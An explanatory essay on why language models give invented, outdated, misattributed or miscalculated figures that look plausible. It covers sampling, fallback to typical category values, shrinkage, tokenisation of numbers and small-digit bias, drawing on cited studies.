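# Why language models' wrong numbers look right: invented and outdated figures

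## How a language model comes to write a number, and the ways it can be wrong

Large language models are programs that generate text, including the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT and the AI summaries above Google's search results. People often ask them for figures, such as how much memory a computer has, what a graphics card costs, or which version of a program is current. Many of the answers are correct, but the wrong ones can be hard to spot. For example, a wrong memory size is often one that some other computer really has.

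In OS/2 Museum's *AI Responses May Include Mistakes*, a computing-history blogger recounts searching Google for "PS/2 Model 280" to find details of an IBM server from about 1992. The AI summary described a machine from 1987 with a 286 processor and 1 MB of memory, expandable to 6 MB. The same query gave 640 KB when he ran it again, and a later run gave a maximum of 128 MB, although a 286 can address only 16 MB. The blogger had the model number wrong, and perhaps one run in ten pointed that out. IBM never made a Model 280, so the 640 KB can't have come from a specification sheet for it.

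### From text to a figure

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text: a common word, a piece of a rarer word, a punctuation mark, one or more digits. Given the text so far, the model computes a score $\psi(s)$ for every token $s$ in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(s) = \frac{e^{\psi(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\psi(s')}}$$

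The program picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. In *Numeracy for Language Models*, Spithourakis and Riedel (2018) wrote that a good model of numbers should, at this step, rank "John's height is 1.75 metres" above "John's height is 999.999 metres". This ranking depends on plausibility, so a model can get it right without any information about John.

The number a model writes also depends on how the program chooses a token. Suppose that after "the card has" a model gives a probability of 40% to 8 GB, 30% to 16 GB, 20% to 12 GB and 10% to 24 GB. If the program always takes the most likely token, the answer is 8 GB every time. If it samples, drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, the answer is 16 GB in about three runs out of ten. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities by dividing every score by a number $T$ before the softmax. At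 $T = 0.5$ the four probabilities become about 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) explains that at a temperature of zero the model always selects the most probable token.

Sampling would explain Google's changing answers about the Model 280, though the search results behind each summary may also have changed. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a clearer example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Scattered answers like these suggest that no single date had most of the probability. Identical answers would be weaker evidence that one date did, because a program that always picks the most likely token will keep repeating the same wrong date.

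The scores come from training. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token across a huge body of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve the predictions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, points out that this text has no true-or-false labels. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns, but errors about a pet's birthday remain because birthdays follow no pattern. A memory size is in between, since patterns narrow it down to a few common sizes but don't determine which one this card has. In post-training, developers train the model further on instructions, preferences and rewards so that it answers questions instead of only continuing text.

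What a model can recall from its weights alone is its parametric memory. When the user pastes a document into the prompt, or a search tool fetches a page, the model only has to find the figure there and copy it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested these abilities separately. On factual questions without any tools, Claude 4.5 Opus was right 30.6% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 76.4%. On a different set of questions, with a search tool, they scored 73.2% and 83.8%. Because the questions differ, the gap does not measure how much search adds, and newer models have since replaced both. A newer model can be better at one ability and worse at another. Gemini 3 Pro was much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at recall (76.4% against 63.2%) but worse at keeping to a supplied document (69.0% against 74.2%).

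A model can give wrong figures even when it has access to the source. At Microsoft's launch demonstration of its Bing chatbot, an executive asked it for the key takeaways from the clothing company Gap's latest earnings report. The chatbot gave an adjusted operating margin of 5.9%, one of several figures that the researcher Dmitri Brereton found to be wrong (Fortune, 2023).

### Four kinds of wrong figure

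An invented figure was never true of the thing described and has no source. The 128 MB limit of the Model 280 is one.

An outdated figure was once correct but no longer is. Until January 2025, Nvidia's top consumer graphics card was the RTX 4090, which has 16,384 CUDA cores (small processing units). The RTX 5090 then came out with 21,760. A model trained mostly on text from before the change is likely to give the old number when asked how many CUDA cores Nvidia's top consumer card has.

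A misattributed figure is a real value attached to the wrong item, date, metric or experiment. Gupta and Choudhary (2025), in *Fact Grounded Attention*, asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, which USB-C version the iPhone 15 has. The model answered 3.0, which is correct for the iPhone 15 Pro but not for the iPhone 15, which has 2.0.

A miscalculated figure comes from a faulty count or sum, even though the question contains everything needed to get it right. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1.

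These categories describe where a figure came from, which readers can seldom tell from the figure itself. The 16,384 figure is an example. In Tom's Hardware's *Google and Bing AI Bots Hallucinate AMD 9950X3D, Nvidia RTX 5090 Ti*, a journalist asked Google's Bard chatbot about products that did not exist. Bard's table of specifications gave 16,384 CUDA cores to a Radeon, an AMD card, although only Nvidia cards have CUDA cores. Bard may have taken the number from the RTX 4090, which would make it misattributed. But 16,384 is also a power of two, the sort of number that could follow "cores" in any table of this kind, so Bard may have invented it and matched the real card by luck. If a chatbot gave the same number when asked about Nvidia's best card today, the number would probably be outdated.

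Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, tried to settle such questions by searching large bodies of training text. They sorted errors by whether the text contained the correct fact, a wrong or out-of-context version of it, or neither, and noted that the first two can both hold for one error. Their clearest result concerns names of software packages. Eight models, now old, wrote code that imported packages missing from the official Python index, and between 38% and 72% of those names appeared in the text. They included deprecated packages, files private to one project, and parts of other packages. The percentages are rough because, for seven of the eight models, the researchers had to use a stand-in for the real training data. Still, a check against the index would have marked all of these names as invented, and when a figure is said to have no source, that too usually means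 that nobody has found one.

Outright invention may be less common than false descriptions of real things. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that write software documentation, found fabricated content in 6.1% of submissions and false descriptions of real features in 36.6%. One agent wrote that version 4 of Helm, a tool for installing software on server clusters, uses a certain method by default for installing and upgrading, but that method is the default only for new installations. *DoGBench* acknowledges that one could reasonably call this error a hallucination too, so the six-to-one ratio depends on how one defines fabrication. The ratio also covers statements of all kinds, not only numbers.

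The way to fix a wrong number depends on how it went wrong. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has complained that shopping agents often display incorrect prices, according to Fortune (2025). He was talking about competitors, so his claim deserves some skepticism. But if he is right, the agents need fresher data if the prices are last month's, better matching if they belong to another size or seller, and a way to look prices up if they are invented.

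### Two claims behind "plausibility bias"

"Plausibility bias" here means that a model's wrong figures tend to be closer to typical values of their kind than the true figures are. The term describes this tendency but doesn't explain it, and it is not an established technical term. It also makes it easy to confuse two claims that need different evidence.

The range claim is that wrong figures fall within the normal range for their kind. Testing it means comparing wrong figures with the category distribution, which is how often each value occurs among all things of that kind. The displacement claim is that wrong figures are shifted from the true value toward typical values, so testing it also requires the true value of every item. The Model 280 has no true memory size, so Google's answers about it can help test only the range claim.

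Either claim can be true without the other. If a model's errors were all within 3% of the truth, half too high and half too low, its wrong figures would be in the normal range with no overall shift toward the typical value. A figure for a very unusual item could move halfway toward the typical value and still look odd.

A plausible figure can also be far from the true one. Gupta and Choudhary asked the same small model how many processor cores Apple's M3 Max chip has. It answered 4, and the correct answer in their data is 14. Four cores is ordinary for a laptop, but the M3 Max is unusual. The more unusual the true value, the further an ordinary answer will be from it. A baseline in Spithourakis and Riedel's work, which always predicts the median number, gives an idea of how large such errors can be. Its typical error was 52% of the true value on hospital records and 99% on scientific articles.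 Those medians pool many kinds of quantity, so a median for one kind alone would presumably do better.

The model's wrong answer about the M3 Max is a more typical value than the correct one. So is another from the same test, in which the model gave a Tesla Model Y five seats and the answer key has seven. But the model got 1,037 of 1,107 specification questions wrong, and the paper, which promotes its authors' own remedy, prints only a few of the errors. Only a count of the errors could show whether they tend toward typical values.

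Here is a simple one. For each wrong answer, let $t$ be the true value, $m$ the model's figure and $c$ the centre of the category, for which the median will do. The error is centreward if $m$ lies on the same side of $t$ as $c$ does:

$$(m - t)(c - t) > 0$$

An error is centreward if the model's figure is on the same side of the true value as the centre, $c$, even if it overshoots $c$. The measure is the share of errors that are centreward, excluding items whose true value is exactly $c$. If errors were symmetric around the truth, this share would be about 50%. With 200 independent errors, chance alone would rarely take it outside 43% to 57%, so a share of 70% would be strong evidence that errors are displaced toward the centre.

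The 50% baseline can be misleading. If the true benchmark score is 97%, a wrong figure can be at most three points too high but up to 97 points too low, so the errors cannot be symmetric. A model that overestimates everything will seem to err toward the centre on items below it and away from the centre on items above it, so it helps to report the two groups separately. The centre also has to come from real data, not from the model. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, a model at temperature zero put the average time spent watching television at 3.5 hours a day and the ideal at 2, and gave a sample value of 2.5.

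The direction of a model's errors doesn't show how far its figures lie from the centre. Suppose a model ignores the question and draws a random member of the category. If the items are a fair sample of that category, about 75% of its errors will be centreward, but its figures will be no more typical, on average, than the true ones. A model that always answered with the median would score 100%, and its figures would be more typical. To establish plausibility bias in the full sense, we therefore also have to compare the distances $|m - c|$ and $|t - c|$.

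The best evidence of displacement so far comes from a related task. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 open models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate, and collected 2.51 million answers. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the switch at around two million. For each tenfold increase in the true value, the models' estimates rose by only 0.52 to 0.79 of a power of ten. People show a similar pull toward the middle when they judge magnitudes. The effect is consistent, but it explains a median of only 17% of the variation in error from one question to the next. The study also doesn't show whether the memory sizes and prices that models give from parametric memory lean toward the typical memory size or price, because its models were reasoning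 their way to an estimate and the pull was toward the middle of a very mixed set of quantities.

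## What the model falls back on when it lacks the specific fact

A language model can produce a memory size for any graphics card, even one that its training text never mentioned. If it doesn't recall the card's actual memory size, it can fall back on a guess based on how memory sizes are distributed across graphics cards.

### Learning the category before the item

The best evidence that models learn such distributions, and learn them first, comes from an experiment with invented people. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) made up 64,000 people and gave each a unique name and six attributes: a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. They drew the values at random, with 100 possible majors and 500 possible employers, so a model could get someone's major right only by luck or by having learned it. They then trained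 a small model (8 layers, 44 million parameters) on biographies assembled from sentence templates. To rule out simple copying, they tested it on new sentences about the same people.

Their main measure was the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Suppose a model has learned which majors exist and how common each one is, but nothing about individuals. The lowest average loss it can reach is the entropy of the category distribution $C$:

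$$H = -\sum_v C(v)\ln C(v)$$

If 100 majors are equally common, a model that has learned only how common each major is gives each one a probability of 1%, and its loss is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. Zucchet and colleagues call the average of this loss over the attributes the "no knowledge baseline".

Their model reached the baseline very early in training and stalled. It could write a plausible major for anybody, but the major was unrelated to the person. It started to learn who had studied what only after the stall. The stall lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, perhaps because a model has to process several biographies of the same person before the data show that a major belongs to that person. Larger models, with up to 400 million parameters, went through the same phases.

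During the stall, the model was learning how much weight to give each earlier token when predicting the next one, a weighting called attention. Early on, when it was about to write a major, it gave less weight to the name and more to the surrounding words, which showed only that a major came next. The weight on the name then rose throughout the stall. When the researchers restarted training from scratch but supplied the attention patterns of a model already past the stall, the stall did not occur.

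A model learns more about items that appear more often in its training data. In one training run with 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared eight times as often as the rest, the model was reliably right about the frequent people but right only about half the time about the others. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also found that a fact's frequency strongly predicted whether OLMo, an open model trained on ordinary text, could recall it. A model is therefore more likely to be right about a widely reviewed graphics card than about an obscure one.

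Zucchet and colleagues drew the values evenly, so no major was more common than another. Their experiment shows that a model learns the distribution first, but not how strongly it leans toward common values when the distribution is uneven. Some memory sizes are much more common than others, so the same process should favour the common ones, but this is an inference.

The model's well-calibrated guessing during the stall also didn't last. The researchers tested it on 16,000 people left out of training. Soon after the stall, as the model began to learn about the people in its training data, its loss on the people left out rose above the no-knowledge baseline, which is the loss of a model that ignores names. Overconfidence can have this effect. If a model puts half its probability on one major for no good reason and spreads the rest evenly, the true major usually gets only 0.5%, which raises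 the loss from 4.6 to about 5.3. The model was still less confident about people it hadn't seen than about people it had, so low confidence remained some indication that it was guessing.

Zucchet and colleagues leave open why the model favours a particular value for an unfamiliar person. They raise the possibility that names can be stored so close together in the network's memory that it confuses a new name with a familiar one. If the same happens with graphics cards, the model could give an unfamiliar card the memory size of a card with a similar name. This misattributed figure could be a common value or a rare one.

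### How the subject and the relation add up

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied how Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Each candidate token's score is close to a sum of contributions from the network's parts, so they could measure how much each part added to the scores of "Italy" and the other candidates.

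Some attention heads (the units that fetch information from earlier tokens) drew on "Colosseum" and raised the scores of things connected with it, such as Italy and Rome. Other heads drew on "country of" and raised the scores of many countries, including Italy, almost regardless of the building. Mixed heads did both. The MLP layers, which process each position separately, also raised the scores of countries in general. Most of these parts could not have found the answer alone. Italy scored highest because both the building and the request for a country raised its score. The heads that drew on the subject were fairly crude, and one of them raised the score of "basketball" even when the prompt was "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

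Write $r(v)$ for everything that the relation ("country of") adds to the score of a value $v$, and $s(v)$ for everything that the subject adds. The softmax turns the sum of scores into a product:

$$p(v) \propto e^{r(v)}\, e^{s(v)}$$

If the model has stored little about the subject, $s(v)$ is about the same for every value and cancels out, which leaves $p(v) \propto e^{r(v)}$, and $r(v)$ still differs between values. When the prompt asked for a capital, the relation heads raised the scores of some cities more than others, and by similar amounts whichever country the prompt named. So with a weak subject, the answer would come from a ranking of capitals, or of memory sizes, that stays about the same across subjects.

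Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, so their account covers successful recall, not cases where the model lacks the fact. They also saw preliminary signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

Newer work supports the idea that the category also comes first inside the network. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) copied the internal state at the last token of one prompt into another prompt, one layer at a time, and recorded how the answer changed. In one test, the receiving prompt asked for the capital of France and the copied state came from a prompt about the language of Japan. Copies from middle layers tended to change the answer to "French", so they carried the request for a language but not the country. Copies from late layers tended to change it to "Japanese". Across four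 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the copied relation (here, "language of") began to determine the output 10 to 16 layers before the copied item ("Japan") did.

The information about the item existed much earlier, at the word "France", but hadn't yet reached the position where the network produces its answer. Halfway through the calculation, the network is therefore set to produce some language, or some memory size, but nothing at that position determines which one. Agarwal used only familiar items, so we don't know what the late layers do when the network has little information about the item.

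Models also seem to add up separate contributions when they recall facts that depend on a date. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found two parallel routes by which a date in the question affects the answer, and their contributions added up in four open models. Still, dividing recall into subject parts and relation parts is probably too neat. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) studied the smallest sets of layers that suffice for a correct answer and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

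### A worked example with memory sizes

The following example uses made-up numbers and a deliberately simple formula. Suppose that 40% of the graphics cards in some category have 16 GB of memory, 30% have 24 GB, 15% have 48 GB, 10% have 32 GB and 5% have 20 GB. Let $k$, between 0 and 1, be the strength of the model's memory of a particular card. The probability of each answer is then

$$P(v) = k\,[v \text{ is true}] + (1-k)\,C(v)$$

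where the bracket equals 1 for the true value and 0 for any other.

For a 20 GB card with $k = 0.3$, the true answer gets a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 33.5%, and 16 GB gets 28%, so a program that always picks the most likely answer is right. With $k = 0.2$, the true answer gets 24% and 16 GB gets 32%, so the program is wrong. For a 16 GB card, the same $k = 0.2$ gives the true answer 52%. The model remembers both cards equally well but gets the ordinary one right and the unusual one wrong.

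In general, the true value $t$ wins when $k/(1-k)$ exceeds the gap between the largest share in the category and the share of $t$. That gives these thresholds:

| True memory size | Share of the category | Memory strength $k$ needed for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | 40% | none |
| 24 GB | 30% | above 9% |
| 48 GB | 15% | above 20% |
| 32 GB | 10% | above 23% |
| 20 GB | 5% | above 26% |

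The first row complicates testing. With $k = 0$ for every card, the program would answer 16 GB every time and be right for about 40% of a fair sample, so a correct answer is weak evidence of recall when the correct value is common. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) addresses this problem for other kinds of fact by separating exact recall from guesswork and from heuristics such as relying on the look of a person's name. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (2021) observed that models do well on attributes with few possible values, such as nationality, and badly on rare or unique values, which include many numbers.

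The formula mixes probabilities, but the network described by Chughtai and colleagues adds scores, which amounts to multiplying probabilities. The subject then has to raise the odds of 20 GB against 16 GB by a factor of more than 8, but the odds of 24 GB against 16 GB by a factor of only 1.33. These thresholds differ from the formula's, but the order of difficulty among the cards is the same.

The formula also leaves out the overconfidence that Zucchet and colleagues found. Suppose the model doesn't remember a card but gives half its probability to a similarly named card's 48 GB. Then 48 GB gets 57.5% and 16 GB only 20%. If this happens often, wrong figures will be less typical than the formula suggests.

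Checking whether errors move toward the median can also miss plausibility bias when an attribute has a few popular values. The median size in this category is 24 GB, but the most common is 16 GB. If the model gives 16 GB for a 20 GB card, its figure has moved away from the median, so the error isn't counted as centreward. A better measure for such attributes is the share of errors in which the model's figure is more common in the category than the true one, leaving out ties. On a fair sample of cards, a model that drew sizes at random from the category would score about 50%, and one that always fell back on the most common size would score 100%.

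### Quantities on a continuous scale

Prices, scores and populations can take so many values that no single one dominates. Here shrinkage is a better description:

$$\text{estimate} = w\,m + (1-w)\,\mu$$

In this formula, $m$ is the value the model's memory points to, $\mu$ is the average of the category, and $w$ is the weight on the memory. Suppose $m$ is a benchmark score of 92, $\mu$ is 75, and $w$ is 0.4. The estimate is 0.4 × 92 + 0.6 × 75 = 81.8, about ten points too low if the memory was right.

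Statisticians use this formula on purpose. If true scores vary around the average with variance $\tau^2$, and the memory has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, the weight that gives the smallest average squared error is

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With $\tau^2 = 100$ and $\sigma^2 = 150$, this weight is 0.4 and the average squared error is 60. Using the memory without adjustment would give an error of 150, and always answering 75 would give 100. So shrinkage can be the best way to guess overall and still produce figures that are too low for the highest scores and too high for the lowest. In a recalled economic series, it would lower the peaks and raise the troughs.

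The formula can describe a language model only if the model's memory holds magnitudes approximately, and some evidence suggests that it does. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, fitted linear formulas to the internal states of Llama 3 8B and predicted people's birth and death years and the latitudes of places with an $R^2$ above 0.8. When they pushed the internal state along the fitted direction, the model changed its answers to questions such as whether one person was born before another, but for latitude the push worked little better than a random one. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) reports fits of 0.67 to 0.79 for populations across four models.

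These representations are rough, since an $R^2$ of 0.8 leaves errors with a standard deviation about 45% as large as that of the true values. Yet El-Shangiti and colleagues kept only entities that the model had answered questions about correctly, so the model must have had access to the exact years in a form that the linear formula missed. Perhaps only the rough magnitude remains when the exact value is too weak to recall.

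Memory sizes don't follow the shrinkage formula, because averaging them gives sizes that don't exist. The category mean in the worked example is 25 GB, so for a 20 GB card and $w = 0.4$, the formula gives 23 GB. Training text hardly ever mentions a graphics card with 23 GB, so a model will give that answer almost no probability. The model combines probabilities, not the numbers themselves. A rough idea of "somewhere around 20" raises the scores of both 16 GB and 24 GB, and the model is likely to answer with the more common of the two.

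### Falling back when the information is available

Calorie estimates offer a direct measurement of the pull toward typical values. Riccio, Maturo and Brezeanu (2026), in *Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights*, asked seven open models for the calories in 168 foods, each at nine weights from a quarter of a typical serving to four times as much. They measured the elasticity, $\beta$, of the estimate with respect to weight, where $\beta = 1$ means that doubling the weight doubles the estimate. In all seven models, the estimates rose less than proportionally with weight. Three models were nearly proportional, with $\beta$ from 0.954 to 0.979, and the other four ranged from 0.548 to 0.709.

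On a logarithmic scale, this is the shrinkage formula with $\beta$ in place of $w$. For Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, $\beta = 0.709$. If a typical serving of a food has 200 kcal, the formula predicts that the model will estimate a quarter of a serving at $200 \times 0.25^{0.709}$, or about 75 kcal, instead of 50. For four servings, it predicts about 534 kcal instead of 800. These predictions are 1.50 and 0.67 times the true values, close to the model's measured ratios of 1.47 and 0.67.

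The models had the information to do better. They nearly always restated the weight correctly. When the researchers asked separately for the calories per 100 g, the four models with the strongest pull had typical errors of only 11% to 21%. Multiplying each model's own calorie density by the weight in ordinary code reduced the typical error at the extreme weights from a factor of 1.47–2.43 to 1.20–1.38. Putting the correct density in the prompt almost removed the pull in three of the four. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, was still right only 23% of the time. In 28% of its answers, it misattributed the calories per 100 g to the whole portion.

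So a model can fall back on a typical value even when it could have recalled or computed the right one. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about comparisons of entities such as cities and rivers, where models often didn't use the numerical knowledge they had. In the worked example, $k$ depends on the question as well as the card, and rewording the question or adding a step can raise it.

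A larger model was not necessarily safer. Llama-3.3-70B had an elasticity of 0.694, almost the same as Phi-4, which has a fifth of its parameters. At the typical serving, the four worst models overestimated by only 2% to 10% on average, so a test using ordinary portions would have missed the problem. Riccio and colleagues found that the pull grew in five of the seven models when they dropped the detailed instructions and asked only for a number, which is closer to how people ask.

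### Where the fallback values come from

A model learns from text how common each value is in a category, and those frequencies may not match the real ones. For example, reviewers may write far more about expensive graphics cards than cheap ones, which would make large memory sizes more common in the training text than in shops. Post-training then affects how likely the model is to guess from these frequencies when it lacks the specific fact.

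Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried to recover GPT-4's priors, the probabilities it assigns to possible values before it has any details. They used each of its estimates to build the next question. Under the method's assumptions, a long enough chain of estimates produces samples from the prior. For everyday quantities, GPT-4's priors broadly resembled those that earlier studies had found in people. GPT-4 is an old model and the resemblance was qualitative, but it would help explain why wrong figures look right. If a model's prior is similar to a reader's, its fallback guess will be close to what the reader would have guessed.

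Different models also tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study of Fermi problems. Their errors had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 even after the researchers removed the general tendency to guess toward the middle. Similar training text is one possible cause, though the study doesn't establish the cause. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%.

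*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) shows algebraically how a shared bias affects priors. If every estimate contains the same bias $b$, the average of $K$ estimates converges on the truth plus $b$, while its apparent variance shrinks in proportion to $1/K$. Asking the model more times therefore makes the wrong value look more certain.

### Measured errors on hardware specifications

Direct measurements on hardware are scarce. The closest is Gupta and Choudhary's test, in which Llama 3.2 3B got 6% of the specification questions right. A model with no memory of individual cards, but with the right category distribution, could score 40% on the memory sizes in the worked example. So either most of the questions had far more possible answers than memory sizes do, or the fallback of a model this small is much less orderly than the formula assumes, or both. The calorie results are a better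 measurement, but they concern quantities that a model can calculate, unlike a card's memory, which can't be worked out from its name.

A direct test would need only a full list of cards with their memory sizes, a measure of how often each card appears in ordinary text, and models without access to search. If the account in this section is right, then among cards that appear about equally often, models should give wrong answers more often for those with rare memory sizes, and most of the wrong answers should be sizes more common than the true one.

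## How digits, rounding and format shape the figure

In the examples so far, a model chose a whole value, such as 16 GB, in one step. It writes longer figures in pieces, over several steps. If it recalls only the rough size of a figure, it still has to fill in the remaining digits.

### One number, several tokens

The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, determines how a number is split. *Tokenization counts* (2024) reports that the LLaMA and PaLM models used one token per digit, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had separate tokens for numbers of one, two and three digits. Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, according to *IGC* (2025). With single digits, the core count 21760 becomes 2, 1, 7, 6 and 0, while Llama 3.1 splits it into 217 and 60.

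The probability of the whole number is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. For single digits, Spithourakis and Riedel wrote it as

$$p(s) = p(d_1)\,p(d_2 \mid d_1)\cdots p(d_N \mid d_{<N})$$

where each digit depends on the ones before it, and the last "digit" is a marker that ends the number.

The first two digits of a five-digit number largely settle its size. Once the model has written 21, the number must lie between 21,000 and 21,999, so the other three digits can change it by less than 5%. But the length is uncertain until the model stops, because 21 can still become 217 or 2,176, and one digit too many makes a figure about ten times too large. The context usually helps indicate the length, since few graphics cards have only 21 cores, and a comma after the 21 means that at least three more digits will follow.

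Choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely number. Suppose a model gives 16384 a probability of 40%, 21760 a probability of 35% and 20480 a probability of 25%. If each token is a single digit, the first digit has a 60% probability of being 2, so a program that always takes the most likely token writes 2, then 1, and ends up with 21760. If tokens can hold three digits, the first choice is between 163 (40%), 217 (35%) and 204 (25%), so the same program writes 16384. The tokeniser changes the answer even though the probabilities of the three numbers stay the same.

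A later digit can also change while the first stays the same. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for a number between 1 and 30. In one case the model answered 17, but it answered 15 when they increased the activity of a single neuron just before the answer. They removed the edit before the model processed the 1. The text up to that point was the same in both runs, so the second digit changed because of the internal state left over from the edit. They selected this case because the answer switched. On a new prompt, the same edit still shifted the probabilities, but the answer stayed at 17.

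A model might therefore remember a card's core count well enough to get the first two digits of 21,760 right, but not the rest. It would then fill in the rest with digits that usually end a core count, and might write 21,504. The experiment doesn't show that this happens with recalled facts, since any number from 1 to 30 was a correct answer.

### Why 79 is no better than 12

Ordinary training doesn't reward a near miss. Suppose the right answer is 80 and the tokeniser has one token for every two-digit number. The loss is $-\ln p(80)$, so it depends only on the probability of 80. A model that gives half its probability to 80 has a loss of 0.69, whether it gives the other half to 79 or to 12.

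Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, added a penalty for distance. In their more successful version, the penalty is the average distance between the true value $y$ and the values $v_j$ of the number tokens, weighted by the probabilities $p_j$ that the model gives them:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(y) + 0.3\sum_j p_j\,|y - v_j|$$

In the example, the sum is 0.5 for the model that leans toward 79 and 34 for the one that leans toward 12. The other version compares the true value with the model's average prediction, so it can miss errors. If the answer is 4 and the model gives 0 and 8 equal probability, the average is 4 and the penalty is zero.

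With the first version, the accuracy of T5, an old model with 220 million parameters, rose from 64% to 75% on maths questions like those in its training and from 36.7% to 43.2% on harder ones.

The gains in larger models have been much smaller. Zheng, He and colleagues (*DEL*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with several losses and averaged its accuracy over seven benchmarks. Accuracy was 68.3% with ordinary training, 68.8% with the loss from *Regress, Don't Guess*, and 69.2% with another distance-aware loss. It reached 70.6% with their own loss, which sharpens the model's choice of digit without considering distance. In a smaller model, adding a distance penalty to a simpler form of their loss lowered accuracy from 55.1% to 54.3%.

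One reason may be that digits are often symbols, as in dates and addresses, where 3 and 4 may not be close in any useful sense. Another problem is that a penalty based on the distance between digits can misjudge the distance between numbers. If the answer is 500, the last digit of 509 is off by nine and the first digit of 600 is off by only one, so with single-digit tokens and no adjustment for place, 509 gets the larger penalty. Zheng and colleagues give more weight to the higher places. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) uses reinforcement learning instead of a loss on each token.

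Ordinary training can still teach a model about the size of numbers. If most scores in a category are near 80, a model that has learned their distribution will guess near 80. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) defends the ordinary loss for predicting quantities, although it doesn't cover numbers inside running text. Mistral-7B's internal states also hold approximate magnitudes, like those of the models in the previous section. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that magnitudes read from these states had a median error of 2.3% on a clean test set and 19% on numbers in scientific papers.

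Modelling numbers as points on a line can reduce error on some kinds of text and increase it on others. Spithourakis and Riedel compared a model that wrote numbers digit by digit with one that drew them from a smooth curve. On hospital records, the typical error was 18% for the digit model and 14% for the curve model. On scientific articles, it was 52% for the digit model and 90% for the curve model.

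None of these experiments measured how well a model recalls prices or specifications. When a core count has only one true value, the ordinary training loss does not directly reward a wrong answer for being close to it. If wrong figures are believable anyway, that is more likely because the model has learned which values are typical of the category than because it has learned how close numbers are to each other.

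### Benford's Curse

Training text also contains some digits more often than others. Benford's law gives the probability that a number from many kinds of real data begins with the digit $d$:

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

Benford's law predicts that about 30% of numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Population growth helps show why. A town of 1,000 people has to double before its population starts with a 2, but a town of 9,000 needs to grow by only 11% before its population starts with a 1.

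In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) studied whether language models learn this pattern. They first counted digits in Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text for the open OLMo models, and found that the frequencies closely followed Benford's law.

They then gave six open models seven kinds of maths problem: addition and subtraction, multiplication, division, evaluating functions, finding roots to the nearest whole number, solving linear equations, and continuing sequences. Each kind had more than 1,000 examples, and the researchers balanced the correct answers so that each digit from 0 to 9 made up 10% of the digits. All the models wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, the digit 1 often exceeded 12%, while 8 and 9 were well below 10%.

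The skew was stronger where answers first went wrong. For each wrong answer, the researchers recorded the first digit that differed from the correct one, and in Mistral-7B these digits roughly followed Benford's law. Under that law, digits after the first are spread much more evenly (the second digit is 0 in 12% of cases and 9 in 8.5%). Since the first wrong digit can be anywhere in a number, the model seems to favour small digits in general, not only at the start. The researchers couldn't run this analysis on OLMo or Llama 3.1 8B because their tokens hold several digits.

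Llama 3.1 8B was asked to double the last number in a list ending 2.95, 1.81, 8.26. It made a mistake before it had to calculate anything, taking 1.81 as the last number. When the list ended in 1.05, it chose correctly. In general, it was more accurate when the last number began with 1 or 2 than with 8 or 9.

Shao and colleagues looked for the source of the bias by reading off the digit that each layer would have predicted. The digit 1 had little advantage in the middle layers but a clearer one in the last few. Most of this shift came from the MLP layers. Their neurons' digit preferences, added up over the whole network, had a correlation of 0.949 with the digit frequencies in the training text, though ten digits give very few points to correlate.

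The researchers then disabled the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. They tried this on four models and four of the tasks. These are some of the results:

| Model and task | Share of digit 1, before and after | Answers corrected, as a share of all answers | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, roots | 21.64%, 10.70% | 0.35% | −0.08 |
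| Mistral-7B, sequences | 11.90%, 10.71% | 0.54% | −1.42 |
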